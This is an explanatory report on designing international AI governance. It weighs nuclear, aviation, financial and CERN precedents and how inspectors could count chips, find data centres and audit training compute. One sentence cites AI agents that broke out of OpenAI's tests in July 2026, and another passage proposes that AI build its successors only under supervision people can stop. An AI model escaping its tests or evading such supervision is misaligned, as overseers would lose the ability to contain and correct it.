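Hatz's review includes a suggestion by Hendrycks and colleagues that rival powers could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Such threats would probably make inspection harder. A government that expected an attack on its data centres would have good reason to hide them, and after an attack it might well shut inspectors out, as Iran did.

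### Which parts could carry over to AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most developed proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. National regulators would supervise AI companies, and an International AI Agency would check that the regulators did so properly. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research and share benefits. It could grow out of the network of testing institutes, first by agreeing on safeguards and later by trying out inspections of data centres.

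Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as a counterpart to the NPT, with chips in place of reactors and fuel. Countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their national rules.

| Feature | In the nuclear system | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | Peaceful technology in return for inspection | Advanced chips in return for inspection | The leading AI powers need no outside help |
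| Countable item | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | A chip count does not show what the chips compute |
| Amount that causes concern | 8 kg of plutonium | Training compute, or a capability threshold | The amount needed falls as methods improve |
| States under inspection | Those without nuclear weapons | Those with frontier developers | They are the most powerful states |
| Wider access | Additional Protocol | Visits to undeclared data centres | Trade and military secrets |
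| Enforcement | Board, then Security Council | A new board, then Security Council | The United States and China have vetoes |

People who make the comparison seldom mention that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require inspections in the five countries with the largest nuclear programmes, which had the most to hide. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect Brazil and Kenya but not the United States and China, where nearly all frontier models come from. To be useful, it would have to send inspectors into the leading powers' most valuable facilities, which the treaty's drafters did not attempt.

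The chip bargain has the same weakness. A country that needs to import chips could be persuaded by it, but the United States designs most of the advanced ones and would not depend on anyone's certificate, and China is building its own supply. The agreement might do much to stop dangerous AI from spreading to more countries, which was also the purpose of the NPT, but it would do less about the countries already ahead.

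### Whether there is anything to count

The best-known case against the comparison is Afina and Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software with a vast range of uses, so Afina and Lewis concluded that the IAEA's verification methods would not work for it.

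Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, along with buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each export-controlled nuclear-related good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

The nuclear equation also works for chips. If a country starts the year with 500,000 advanced chips, imports 300,000, scraps 40,000 and can show inspectors 752,000 at the end, 8,000 are missing. Chips can carry serial numbers, so in this respect an AI inspector would have an easier job than a nuclear inspector, who must accept an uncertainty of 80 kg.

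The 8,000 missing chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training compute that several governments have used as the level at which a model deserves extra scrutiny. This assumes they are Nvidia H100s, a type common in 2024, each of which performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A government that lost track of the chips would therefore have some time to look for them, though not much if the thief had newer and faster ones.

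However, an inspector cannot tell what chips are being used for by counting them. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and enrichment to 90 per cent is hard to explain by peaceful needs, but the same chips can forecast the weather or train a model that writes cyberweapons. An AI agency would need other ways to check how data centres use their chips, and these are much less mature than a nuclear inspector's scales and seals. Belfield also admits that the approach would be much less appealing if developers could train models across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power they need.

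On balance, the objection is too strong in its original form, because there is something scarce to count. But an inspector would learn less from counting it than from counting plutonium.

### Copies and company secrets

The accounting equation also depends on material being in only one place at a time. A plant that loses 8 kg of plutonium to theft has 8 kg less, but a developer whose model weights are copied still has them all, so the accounts show no loss. One theft can also supply any number of users. Afina and Lewis thought that open-source AI made containment harder still, and developers have since released many powerful open-weight models.

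An agency could respond by concentrating on the period before release, when a model exists in a few data centres and a single company controls it. It could test the model and check how well the company protects the weights. Belfield notes that in 2024 no company could reliably keep out even organised criminals, so inspectors would have had plenty of work. Thieves would also need chips to run a stolen model, which limits how much they could do with the largest ones. But inspection comes too late once a dangerous model is public, and the nuclear system offers no remedy for that.

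Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because companies also run many nuclear plants. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which then require the operators to keep records and admit inspectors. An AI agency could work the same way, and Belfield expects it would have to deal with only five to ten large companies. The Additional Protocol lets a state restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still do their job.

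It is harder to decide how much an AI inspector could safely see. Knowing the weight of a drum of plutonium does not help anyone build a bomb, but details of how a company trained its best model could be worth billions to a rival. Hatz cites Ding's similar finding that, when the United States cooperated with Russia and China on nuclear safety, more complex technologies required each side to expose more sensitive information and to have more trust. American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories would start with very little of that trust.

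### Where to set the threshold

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that have changed little in decades. Nobody knows the equivalent for AI. Governments have used training compute as a stand-in because, as Belfield explains, they often learn what a model can do only after training, when somebody could already steal or misuse it. A limit on compute lets a regulator act before training.

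But unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the computation needed for a given AI ability falls as training methods improve. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 10²⁵ two years later. This is as though the plutonium required for a bomb fell from 8 kg to less than 1 kg while inspectors kept using the 8 kg threshold. Belfield wants the compute threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models. That would keep the burden on industry low, but it would also let smaller models with the same dangerous abilities as earlier large ones fall below the threshold.

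A capability threshold avoids this, but inspectors can apply it only once the model exists. An agency would probably need both a compute limit to decide which projects to watch and capability tests to decide whether to act. The 1977 nuclear figures show that inspectors can work with imperfect numbers. For AI, someone would have to revise the numbers every year or so, and members would have to accept the revisions without a new treaty each time.

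### Vetoes and political will

If the AI agency's last resort were the Security Council, the United States or China could veto the Council's response to its own breach. In Iran's case, Russia and China were protecting a partner rather than themselves.

An agreement could include consequences that don't require the Council to act. Under Belfield's scheme, exporting states would stop supplying advanced chips to a country that lost its certificate, and could do so the same week. The agency could also publish its findings so that customers and insurers could react. Both measures would work better against a country that buys its AI technology than against one that makes it.

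The nuclear powers accepted a system of inspections when they wanted one. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the Soviet Union and the United States were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting them. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. If they are right, an AI agency would follow an understanding between Washington and Beijing and could not replace it.

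Fear of catastrophe also played a part. Afina and Lewis point out that the world had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas in June 2023 they found no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. There is more evidence now, including the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026, but nothing has frightened governments as much as the atomic bomb did. Even the bomb did not persuade governments to agree on international control in 1946. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that great powers seriously discussed giving up control of the technology for only a few years after the war, until the Cold War ended the opportunity.

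Hatz still defends the comparison because many researchers use it to explain what would fail for AI, or to get ambitious ideas considered, and neither purpose requires the two technologies to be alike. This is a fair defence of the research, but a weaker defence of politicians who ask for "an IAEA for AI". Their listeners will probably picture inspectors who can enter any laboratory and stop a dangerous project, and the IAEA has never had such inspectors.

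### Two candidates for Secretary-General

Grossi himself doubts the idea. At a debate between candidates for UN Secretary-General in July 2026, he said that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult, according to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*. He preferred a "collaborative platform" on which governments and others would agree on rules of behaviour and keep a human in the loop. His reason applies better to the thousands of companies that adapt and use AI than to the handful that train frontier models. But he has also spent years asking for access to sites in Iran, and he may not want a second agency with the same problem.

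Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat of Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga had nominated as the eighth candidate to succeed Guterres, took the opposite view. On 16 September 2026 she told the news agency AFP that the world should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report. She warned that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear arms, and said the United States and China had to agree on the future of AI. Guterres made a gentler comparison in November, naming nuclear energy among the technologies that had earned trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, 2026).

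A-Baki did not say what the rules would be or who would carry out inspections. She presented her friendship with President Trump as an advantage, which it might be, since no agency could inspect American laboratories without the US government's consent. She acknowledged that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto.

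## Aviation, financial and research bodies as models

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, check governments instead, and other countries then decide how to treat a government that fails. Some researchers prefer this arrangement for AI because no foreign inspector would have to enter a company. Others want states to develop AI together, just as European governments collaborate on particle physics at the CERN laboratory.

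### The designs of 2023 and what became of them

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would provide safety researchers with models and computing power. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

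In the same year, the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, listed precedents for each of its seven models.

| Model | Precedent | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | The IPCC | The UN's scientific panel |
| Political consensus and norms | G7, OECD | The AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue |
| Coordination of regulation | ICAO, FATF | The testing institutes' guidance; part of WAICO's mandate |
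| Enforcement of restrictions | IAEA | Nothing |
| Emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Nothing, though Singapore has proposed a pilot for incident reports |
| Joint research | CERN | Joint tests by the institutes, but no shared laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | WAICO's plan to match supply with demand; a UN fund that needs donors |

Governments have mostly adopted the models for studying or discussing AI. Ho and colleagues had expected difficulty with the others, because states need a reason to join a body that will monitor them. They suggested offering members access to AI or computing power, or restricting imports of AI from countries the body has not certified. They compared the second idea to aviation.

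### How aviation standards reach an airline

In late 1944 delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to write rules for international flying. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recounts that the United States, which led in aircraft production, wanted "freedom in the air", while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never fully settled this, and countries still trade landing rights in bilateral deals. But the delegates agreed on weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licences, and ICAO came into existence in 1947.

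Its standards reach an airline in four steps:

1. ICAO adopts standards and recommended practices, which now fill 19 technical annexes to the Chicago Convention.
2. Each state writes them into its own law, and its aviation authority licenses airlines, pilots and aircraft.
3. ICAO audits the state's authority, and can publish a "significant safety concern" if it finds a grave fault.
4. Other states decide whether to let that country's airlines in.

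The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aircraft, but its members can penalise a country that falls short of its minimum standards. The Chicago Convention obliges them to recognise each other's certificates only if these meet the standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends its own inspectors to assess foreign aviation authorities. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country falls into Category 2 if, for example, it lacks the laws it needs to supervise its airlines. Those airlines then cannot expand their services to the United States.

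The European Union keeps a list of banned airlines under a 2005 law. According to EUbusiness, the list can include one airline or every airline from a country, and a total ban keeps aircraft and crews out of European airspace. Britain's own list, the Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Air Safety List* (2025), bars every airline that Afghanistan's authorities have certified.

Indonesia shows the system working. In 2007 the EU banned all Indonesian airlines over "unaddressed safety concerns". It later removed seven from the list, including the national carrier Garuda. In June 2018 the European Commission cleared the rest, after ICAO inspectors had noted marked improvements, according to Airport Technology. The number of banned airlines worldwide had by then fallen to 120, from 287 in 2012, though some of the fall may reflect airlines that closed rather than better safety. Indonesia needed eleven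 years, but because the ban covered all its airlines, even well-run ones had a reason to press their government for reform.

Russia is a less encouraging case. In 2022, under sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, it registered foreign-owned aircraft as Russian while they were still on other countries' registers, which the Chicago Convention forbids. ICAO issued a significant safety concern, the FAA moved Russia to Category 2, and the EU put 22 Russian airlines on its air safety list, according to a chronology from the Flight Safety Foundation (2023). Exclusion works on countries that hope to regain access, but Europe had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines for political reasons, so the safety findings had little further effect on them.

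Aviation's way of handling accidents may transfer to AI more easily than its bans. Airlines, pilots and manufacturers report near misses without fearing that a court will use the reports against them, although regulators still punish gross negligence. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. AI companies would probably be more candid if their reports were protected in the same way, which would help the incident pilot scheme that Singapore's prime minister later proposed. But the protection would have to allow lawsuits based on other evidence, or the bank in Barbados that Mottley described could never recover its losses.

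### How a financial list works

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. The political scientist Robert Trager tells this history in a December 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Greek site Zougla published in translation as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race"). The FATF's membership has grown from 16 to 40. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations, according to *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), a commentary from the British security institute RUSI.

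Governments review each other. If reviewers find serious gaps and the country agrees to fix them by set dates, the FATF may put it on a "grey list". The "blacklist" is for more serious cases and now contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply extra checks to Myanmar.

None of this binds a bank directly. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from American law, and that a grey listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer from the country. Banks often do more than the law requires. Trager points out that a bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars, so many banks would rather drop the client. A listed government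 therefore faces thousands of private decisions that it cannot reverse through negotiation. The FATF cannot precisely control those decisions either, and has to remind banks not to cut off humanitarian aid or the money that migrants send home.

The FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list on 25 October 2024. The country agreed to an action plan, strengthened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and brought more prosecutions. On 19 June 2026 the FATF found the plan substantially complete and arranged a visit to verify the reforms. It removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) says grey-listing can mean slower transactions and higher compliance costs, though leaving the list does not guarantee cheaper loans.

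The FATF has one clear advantage over the nuclear system in that its members also review the strongest countries. In October 2026 they adopted an evaluation of the United States, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. But the threat of being listed carries much less weight with a country whose currency everyone else needs. The burden falls mostly on weaker states. In the least developed countries, reviewers rated effectiveness as low for 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed, which suggests that many of these governments lack the staff and money to comply.

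### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, combined these methods in a proposal for an International AI Organization. It would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) and leave companies to national regulators. Each member would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to them.

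The regime could require members to enforce both bans to keep their certificates. A member that went on trading with an outsider would then risk becoming an outsider itself. The proposal does not cover military and intelligence systems. According to Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a few major players could start the regime.

Trager's 2026 article gives more detail on what the standards might require. States might have to ban the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks, make developers accept outside evaluation, and ensure that AI builds its successors only under strict supervision, in a process that people can stop. Operator control would then become a condition of trade. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months, through a summit declaration like the one that created the FATF.

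#### An invented country fails its audit

Suppose a country called Arvenia has one frontier developer, which earns $6 billion a year, $4.2 billion of it from members' markets. Arvenian law requires independent testing before every release. The auditors find that the regulator has nine employees and examined none of the developer's last three models. They give the government a year to fix this. The developer complains that tests would slow it down, the government does nothing, and the certificate lapses.

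Members then order cloud providers and app stores to drop the developer's models, and give hospitals and banks six months to replace them. Exporters stop shipping chips to Arvenia. The chips already there still work, so the developer can run its current model and even improve it, but it falls behind as its rivals buy newer hardware.

If proper regulation, including the delays, would cost Arvenia $1 billion a year, losing $4.2 billion to avoid it is a bad bargain. In this simple case the government should comply whenever

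*total sales × members' share of sales > cost of complying*

If the developer has $6 billion in sales and the cost is $1 billion, the members need to account for only a sixth of those sales, so a fairly small group of rich markets could be enough. But if Arvenia believes that speed will give it a military or economic lead, it might value the delay at $20 billion, and even the loss of all $6 billion in sales would not persuade it.

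The chip ban also affects a developer that keeps its best model for internal use, which Macron's idea of conditional market access would not. Several countries besides the United States control part of the chip supply. Trager names the Netherlands for lithography machines, Germany for optics, South Korea for memory, and Japan and Taiwan for chip-making materials.

#### What the auditors could miss

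Aircraft are easier to track than AI models because they carry a registration and have to land at airports. A model can answer requests inside another company's software without the customer knowing, or it may have written some of that software's code months earlier. Members could enforce a ban on direct sales of uncertified models fairly well, but tracing every product that such a model had helped to make looks close to impossible.

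Trager argues that compliance would be easy to verify because laws are public, so nobody would need to visit California to learn whether the United States requires incident reports. But a good law, such as the one Arvenia had, may not be effective. An AI body would need to check whether rules are effective as well as whether they exist, as the FATF does. Its auditors would have to see the regulator's files and talk to the regulator's staff, even if they never entered a laboratory.

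AI standards would also be weaker than aviation's, which rest on decades of engineering and accident investigations. Nobody yet has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI, as the UN's scientific panel warned, so a regulator might apply every agreed test and still approve a dangerous model.

Countries that build no models and have no AI regulator could lose access to chips for their universities and hospitals if they failed certification for lack of staff. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trager and colleagues suggested that the organisation could monitor AI on behalf of governments that cannot yet do so. A simpler certificate for countries without large data centres would probably prevent most of this harm.

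### When the leading developers' states stay out

The scheme would be much harder to enforce if the country without a certificate were the United States. Members would have to ban the models that their own companies and public services depend on. Many of the substitutes would come from China, which might not have a certificate either. Washington could also retaliate by withholding chips.

The countries that Trager names could in principle withhold machines and materials from the United States in return, but most are unlikely to do so because they rely on American military protection. Japan and the Netherlands also joined the United States in restricting chip technology for China, as Ho and colleagues note.

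International tax rules are a cautionary example. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD official, says the effort unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States when he returned to office. The other governments still had large markets, but the home country of the biggest technology companies was no longer taking part.

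Trager nevertheless expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do. Companies would gain something from common rules. The patchwork of national AI standards is already raising costs, according to an International Chamber of Commerce report cited by Regroup Playbook. If the United States sets up the industry-funded regulator discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an international body would also have an American authority to audit.

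Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle-sized powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Few developers would abandon all those customers to avoid an audit. But if these countries demanded slower development, both Washington and the companies might decide that staying ahead was worth the lost sales.

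A small club can also decide faster, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may have more trouble recruiting other countries later. China could respond by issuing certificates through WAICO, and a government that failed one audit could then seek an easier one in Shanghai. The two blocs might end up excluding each other's models without making any of them safer.

#### Keeping safety apart from trade

Regroup Playbook draws a different lesson from Chicago. It proposes that governments negotiate safety rules together and leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. More countries could probably sign such an agreement, but it would lack the automatic trade penalties that Trager's scheme depends on.

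As a compromise, an AI body could publish its audits and let each government decide what to do about a failure, as governments do with foreign airlines. Penalties would be uneven, since Europe might ban a model that India still allowed. But no government would have to promise in advance to cut off American AI, which may be the hardest promise to obtain.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, would prefer not to start with a central body. He supports the testing and evaluation in the Norwegian-Finnish call but has doubts about the institution it proposes. On the internet, one organisation writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate addresses, and nobody has authority over the whole network. Komaitis wants governments to build up many centres of expertise first, because governments now depend on AI companies for the evidence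 needed to regulate those companies.

That is a good reason to fund more testers, and certification would need them anyway. But networks mostly follow the internet's standards without being forced to, since a network that ignores them cannot exchange data with the others. A model that has not been through its safety tests works just as well for the customer, so somebody still has to refuse it.

### A CERN for AI

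CERN is a research laboratory with no rules to enforce. Twelve European states founded it near Geneva in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and Germany covers about a fifth. Their physicists share the machines and the data. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

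AI has a similar cost problem, and proposals for a "CERN for AI" are several years old. The Institute for Law & AI describes one from Philipp Slusallek, a German computer scientist, in which the partners would freely share data and knowledge. LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, asked for an international facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips, overseen by democratically elected institutions.

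CERN now works on AI, though only for physics. In October 2026 it agreed with the French company Mistral to develop Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. CERN's chief information officer said the partnership would produce capabilities the whole physics community could share, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Neither partner gave a budget or a timetable.

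#### Why secrecy is a problem

A rival physicist who downloads CERN's data can check a discovery but can't do much harm with it, whereas someone who copies a frontier model's weights gains any ability it has to write cyberweapons. If an AI laboratory had staff from 25 countries, spies could try to get the weights through any of those countries' governments. Restricting access to protect the weights would remove much of the openness that made CERN an attractive example to follow.

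The size of the facility makes this urgent. If LAION's 100,000 chips were H100s, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so an open laboratory could train a model each month that deserved extra scrutiny.

Ho and colleagues proposed a narrower project that would work only on safety. It would divide up sensitive information, control access to models and review research internally. This is more realistic than sharing everything, but many of the project's findings would reach only some members.

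#### Who would control the strongest model

CERN's members can disagree about which experiment gets time on the accelerator, but the decision doesn't make any of them more powerful than the others. The members of a joint AI laboratory, however, might own a system that could do the work of a large company or find weaknesses in another state's defences. They would have to decide who may use it, whether armed forces may, and whether a country that pays a fifth of the bill gets a fifth of the capacity. In the Italian commentary *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, Kettmaier (2026) calls a European version a constitutional act because it would settle who owns and governs the infrastructure.

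Andrea Miotti's proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium would deliberately concentrate all the world's most advanced AI research in a single secure international facility, and everyone else would have to stay below a limit on computing power. The consortium would release breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe. This would remove the race between companies, but governments would still need inspectors to check that nobody was secretly training a model larger than the limit allowed. The consortium's managers would also hold more power than any AI company does today.

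Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to build frontier AI. A smaller membership would make secrets easier to keep, but China would probably see the partnership as a rival programme and speed up its own.

Ho and colleagues' safety project avoids most of these disputes because it would not try to build the strongest model. However, it would need to study companies' models, and the companies might not provide them. It could also draw safety researchers away from those companies.

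## What an inspector of AI could check

A ban on trade in uncertified AI or a limit on projects outside a joint laboratory would work only if somebody could find out what developers were doing. In late 2026 an inspector with enough legal authority could count most advanced chips, visit large data centres, test finished models and question staff. But they could not yet confirm what the chips were computing without seeing information that companies and governments want to keep secret.

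Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged which agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already check that partners were pooling resources for a joint project. They could not yet check compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but the researchers expected them to be able to within the five years. They rated verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years. These ratings are expert judgments, although they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites.

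| Check | What the inspector needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and registers | Records from manufacturers, cloud companies and owners | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for existing ones |
| Declared data centres | Entry to the site | Feasible |
| Undeclared data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, intelligence | Good for large sites that nobody is hiding, poor for small ones |
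| Power use | Meters on site or the utility's records | Good for showing that chips are busy, experimental for showing what they do |
| Records of training runs | Logs, samples of code and data, computers that both sides trust | Prototypes |
| Tests of finished models | The model, ideally including its inner workings | Routine in a few countries, but mostly voluntary |
| Incident reports | Prompt reports and the logs behind them | Compulsory under some laws, with no international scheme |
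| Whistleblowers and interviews | Safe contact with staff | Ready to use, with uncertain results |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to a brief from the United Nations (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could therefore build a register from the sales records of a few companies and follow each new chip to a named data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work for some years, because nobody can currently build a secret factory for such chips.

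Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips, about 5 per cent of the total, would be enough for dozens of large training runs.

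Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI traced only 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for large sites.

An inspector using a register of chip locations would also have to deal with smuggling and remote use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had used Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If the chips were accessed remotely, the register would show nothing wrong, because they would be where their owner said they were, so the inspector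 would also need the cloud company's customer records.

Inspectors could start by using satellite images to look for undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, software that analyses satellite images identified every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

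Electricity records have the same limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW. All this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. They write that inspectors could not rule out a determined state having a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger site would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than the public methods Koopmanschap and Barten studied would allow.

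If the register records every new chip, the search becomes more manageable, because inspectors have to look for hidden chips only when the agreement begins.

### Why a compute threshold has to keep falling

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so a threshold can be converted into chips and days. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and spends 40 per cent of that capacity on useful work. A run of 10²⁶ operations then needs

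*10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds in a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days*

or 29,000 chips for 100 days. They would draw about 29 MW, so satellites would probably spot the site if nobody had disguised it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimated that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years the same capability would need one thirty-sixth of the computation, which about 800 chips could do in 100 days. The chips would draw less than 1 MW, and their building would look much like any other from above.

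Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four would ban training above a set level of compute. These levels differ by a factor of a thousand, and what inspectors could find depends heavily on which one is adopted.

| Operations | Where the figure appears | Chips for 100 days now | Chips for the same capability in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two proposals | 290,000 | 8,000 |
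| 10²⁶ | Extra scrutiny under several governments' rules | 29,000 | 800 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban in one proposal; presumption of "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 80 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in one proposal | 290 | 8 |

Satellites could reliably find the sites for the two highest of the four capability levels today. If efficiency keeps improving at this rate, in two years they could not reliably find the sites for any of the four. The strictest proposal would also have inspectors monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s (about two servers).

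A fixed compute threshold may miss frontier models as well as older capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An international body that began its scrutiny at 10²⁶ would not have examined these models. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, so inspectors would need the company's own records to apply any threshold correctly.

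Lowering the threshold every year would let it keep up with the technology, but it would cover more companies each time, and eventually universities, which would raise the cost of inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first. Chips already on the register would stay there however low the threshold went, so starting the register early would be more useful than setting a very precise threshold.

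### Checking what the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, describes six ways to check whether a large data centre is following the rules. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Because the six are largely independent, a fault in one would not ruin the whole scheme.

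Several of the technical designs use recomputation, in which a trusted computer repeats part of the developer's work. It would go roughly like this:

1. While a model trains, the developer saves copies of it at intervals, along with the code and data used in between.
2. The developer gives the inspector a cryptographic commitment for each file. This is a short string that fixes the contents without revealing them.
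3. Later the inspector picks some intervals at random. A computer that both sides trust checks the files against the commitments and repeats that part of the training.
4. The inspector adds up all the declared work and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time.

Random selection reduces the computation an inspector has to repeat. Suppose the developer has falsified 300 of 10,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 100 chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false interval is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, using 1 per cent of the original computation. This assumes that repeating a false interval always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because researchers still lack dependable tests for records designed to mislead.

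The last step resembles nuclear accounting. If the operator of the 29,000 chips in the example declared only 8 × 10²⁵ operations over the 100 days, a fifth of the chips' capacity would be unexplained. The missing 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough to train a model at twice the EU's threshold. Power readings could help show whether the chips had been idle.

Some of this equipment exists in small trials. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the tools and publishes the results, including failures. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a design that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres.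 Each side would repeat the work on machines it trusted, then compare results with the other.

Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work. New features inside the chips would take years to spread. An outsider also cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, which is a serious difficulty when the two sides distrust each other. China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

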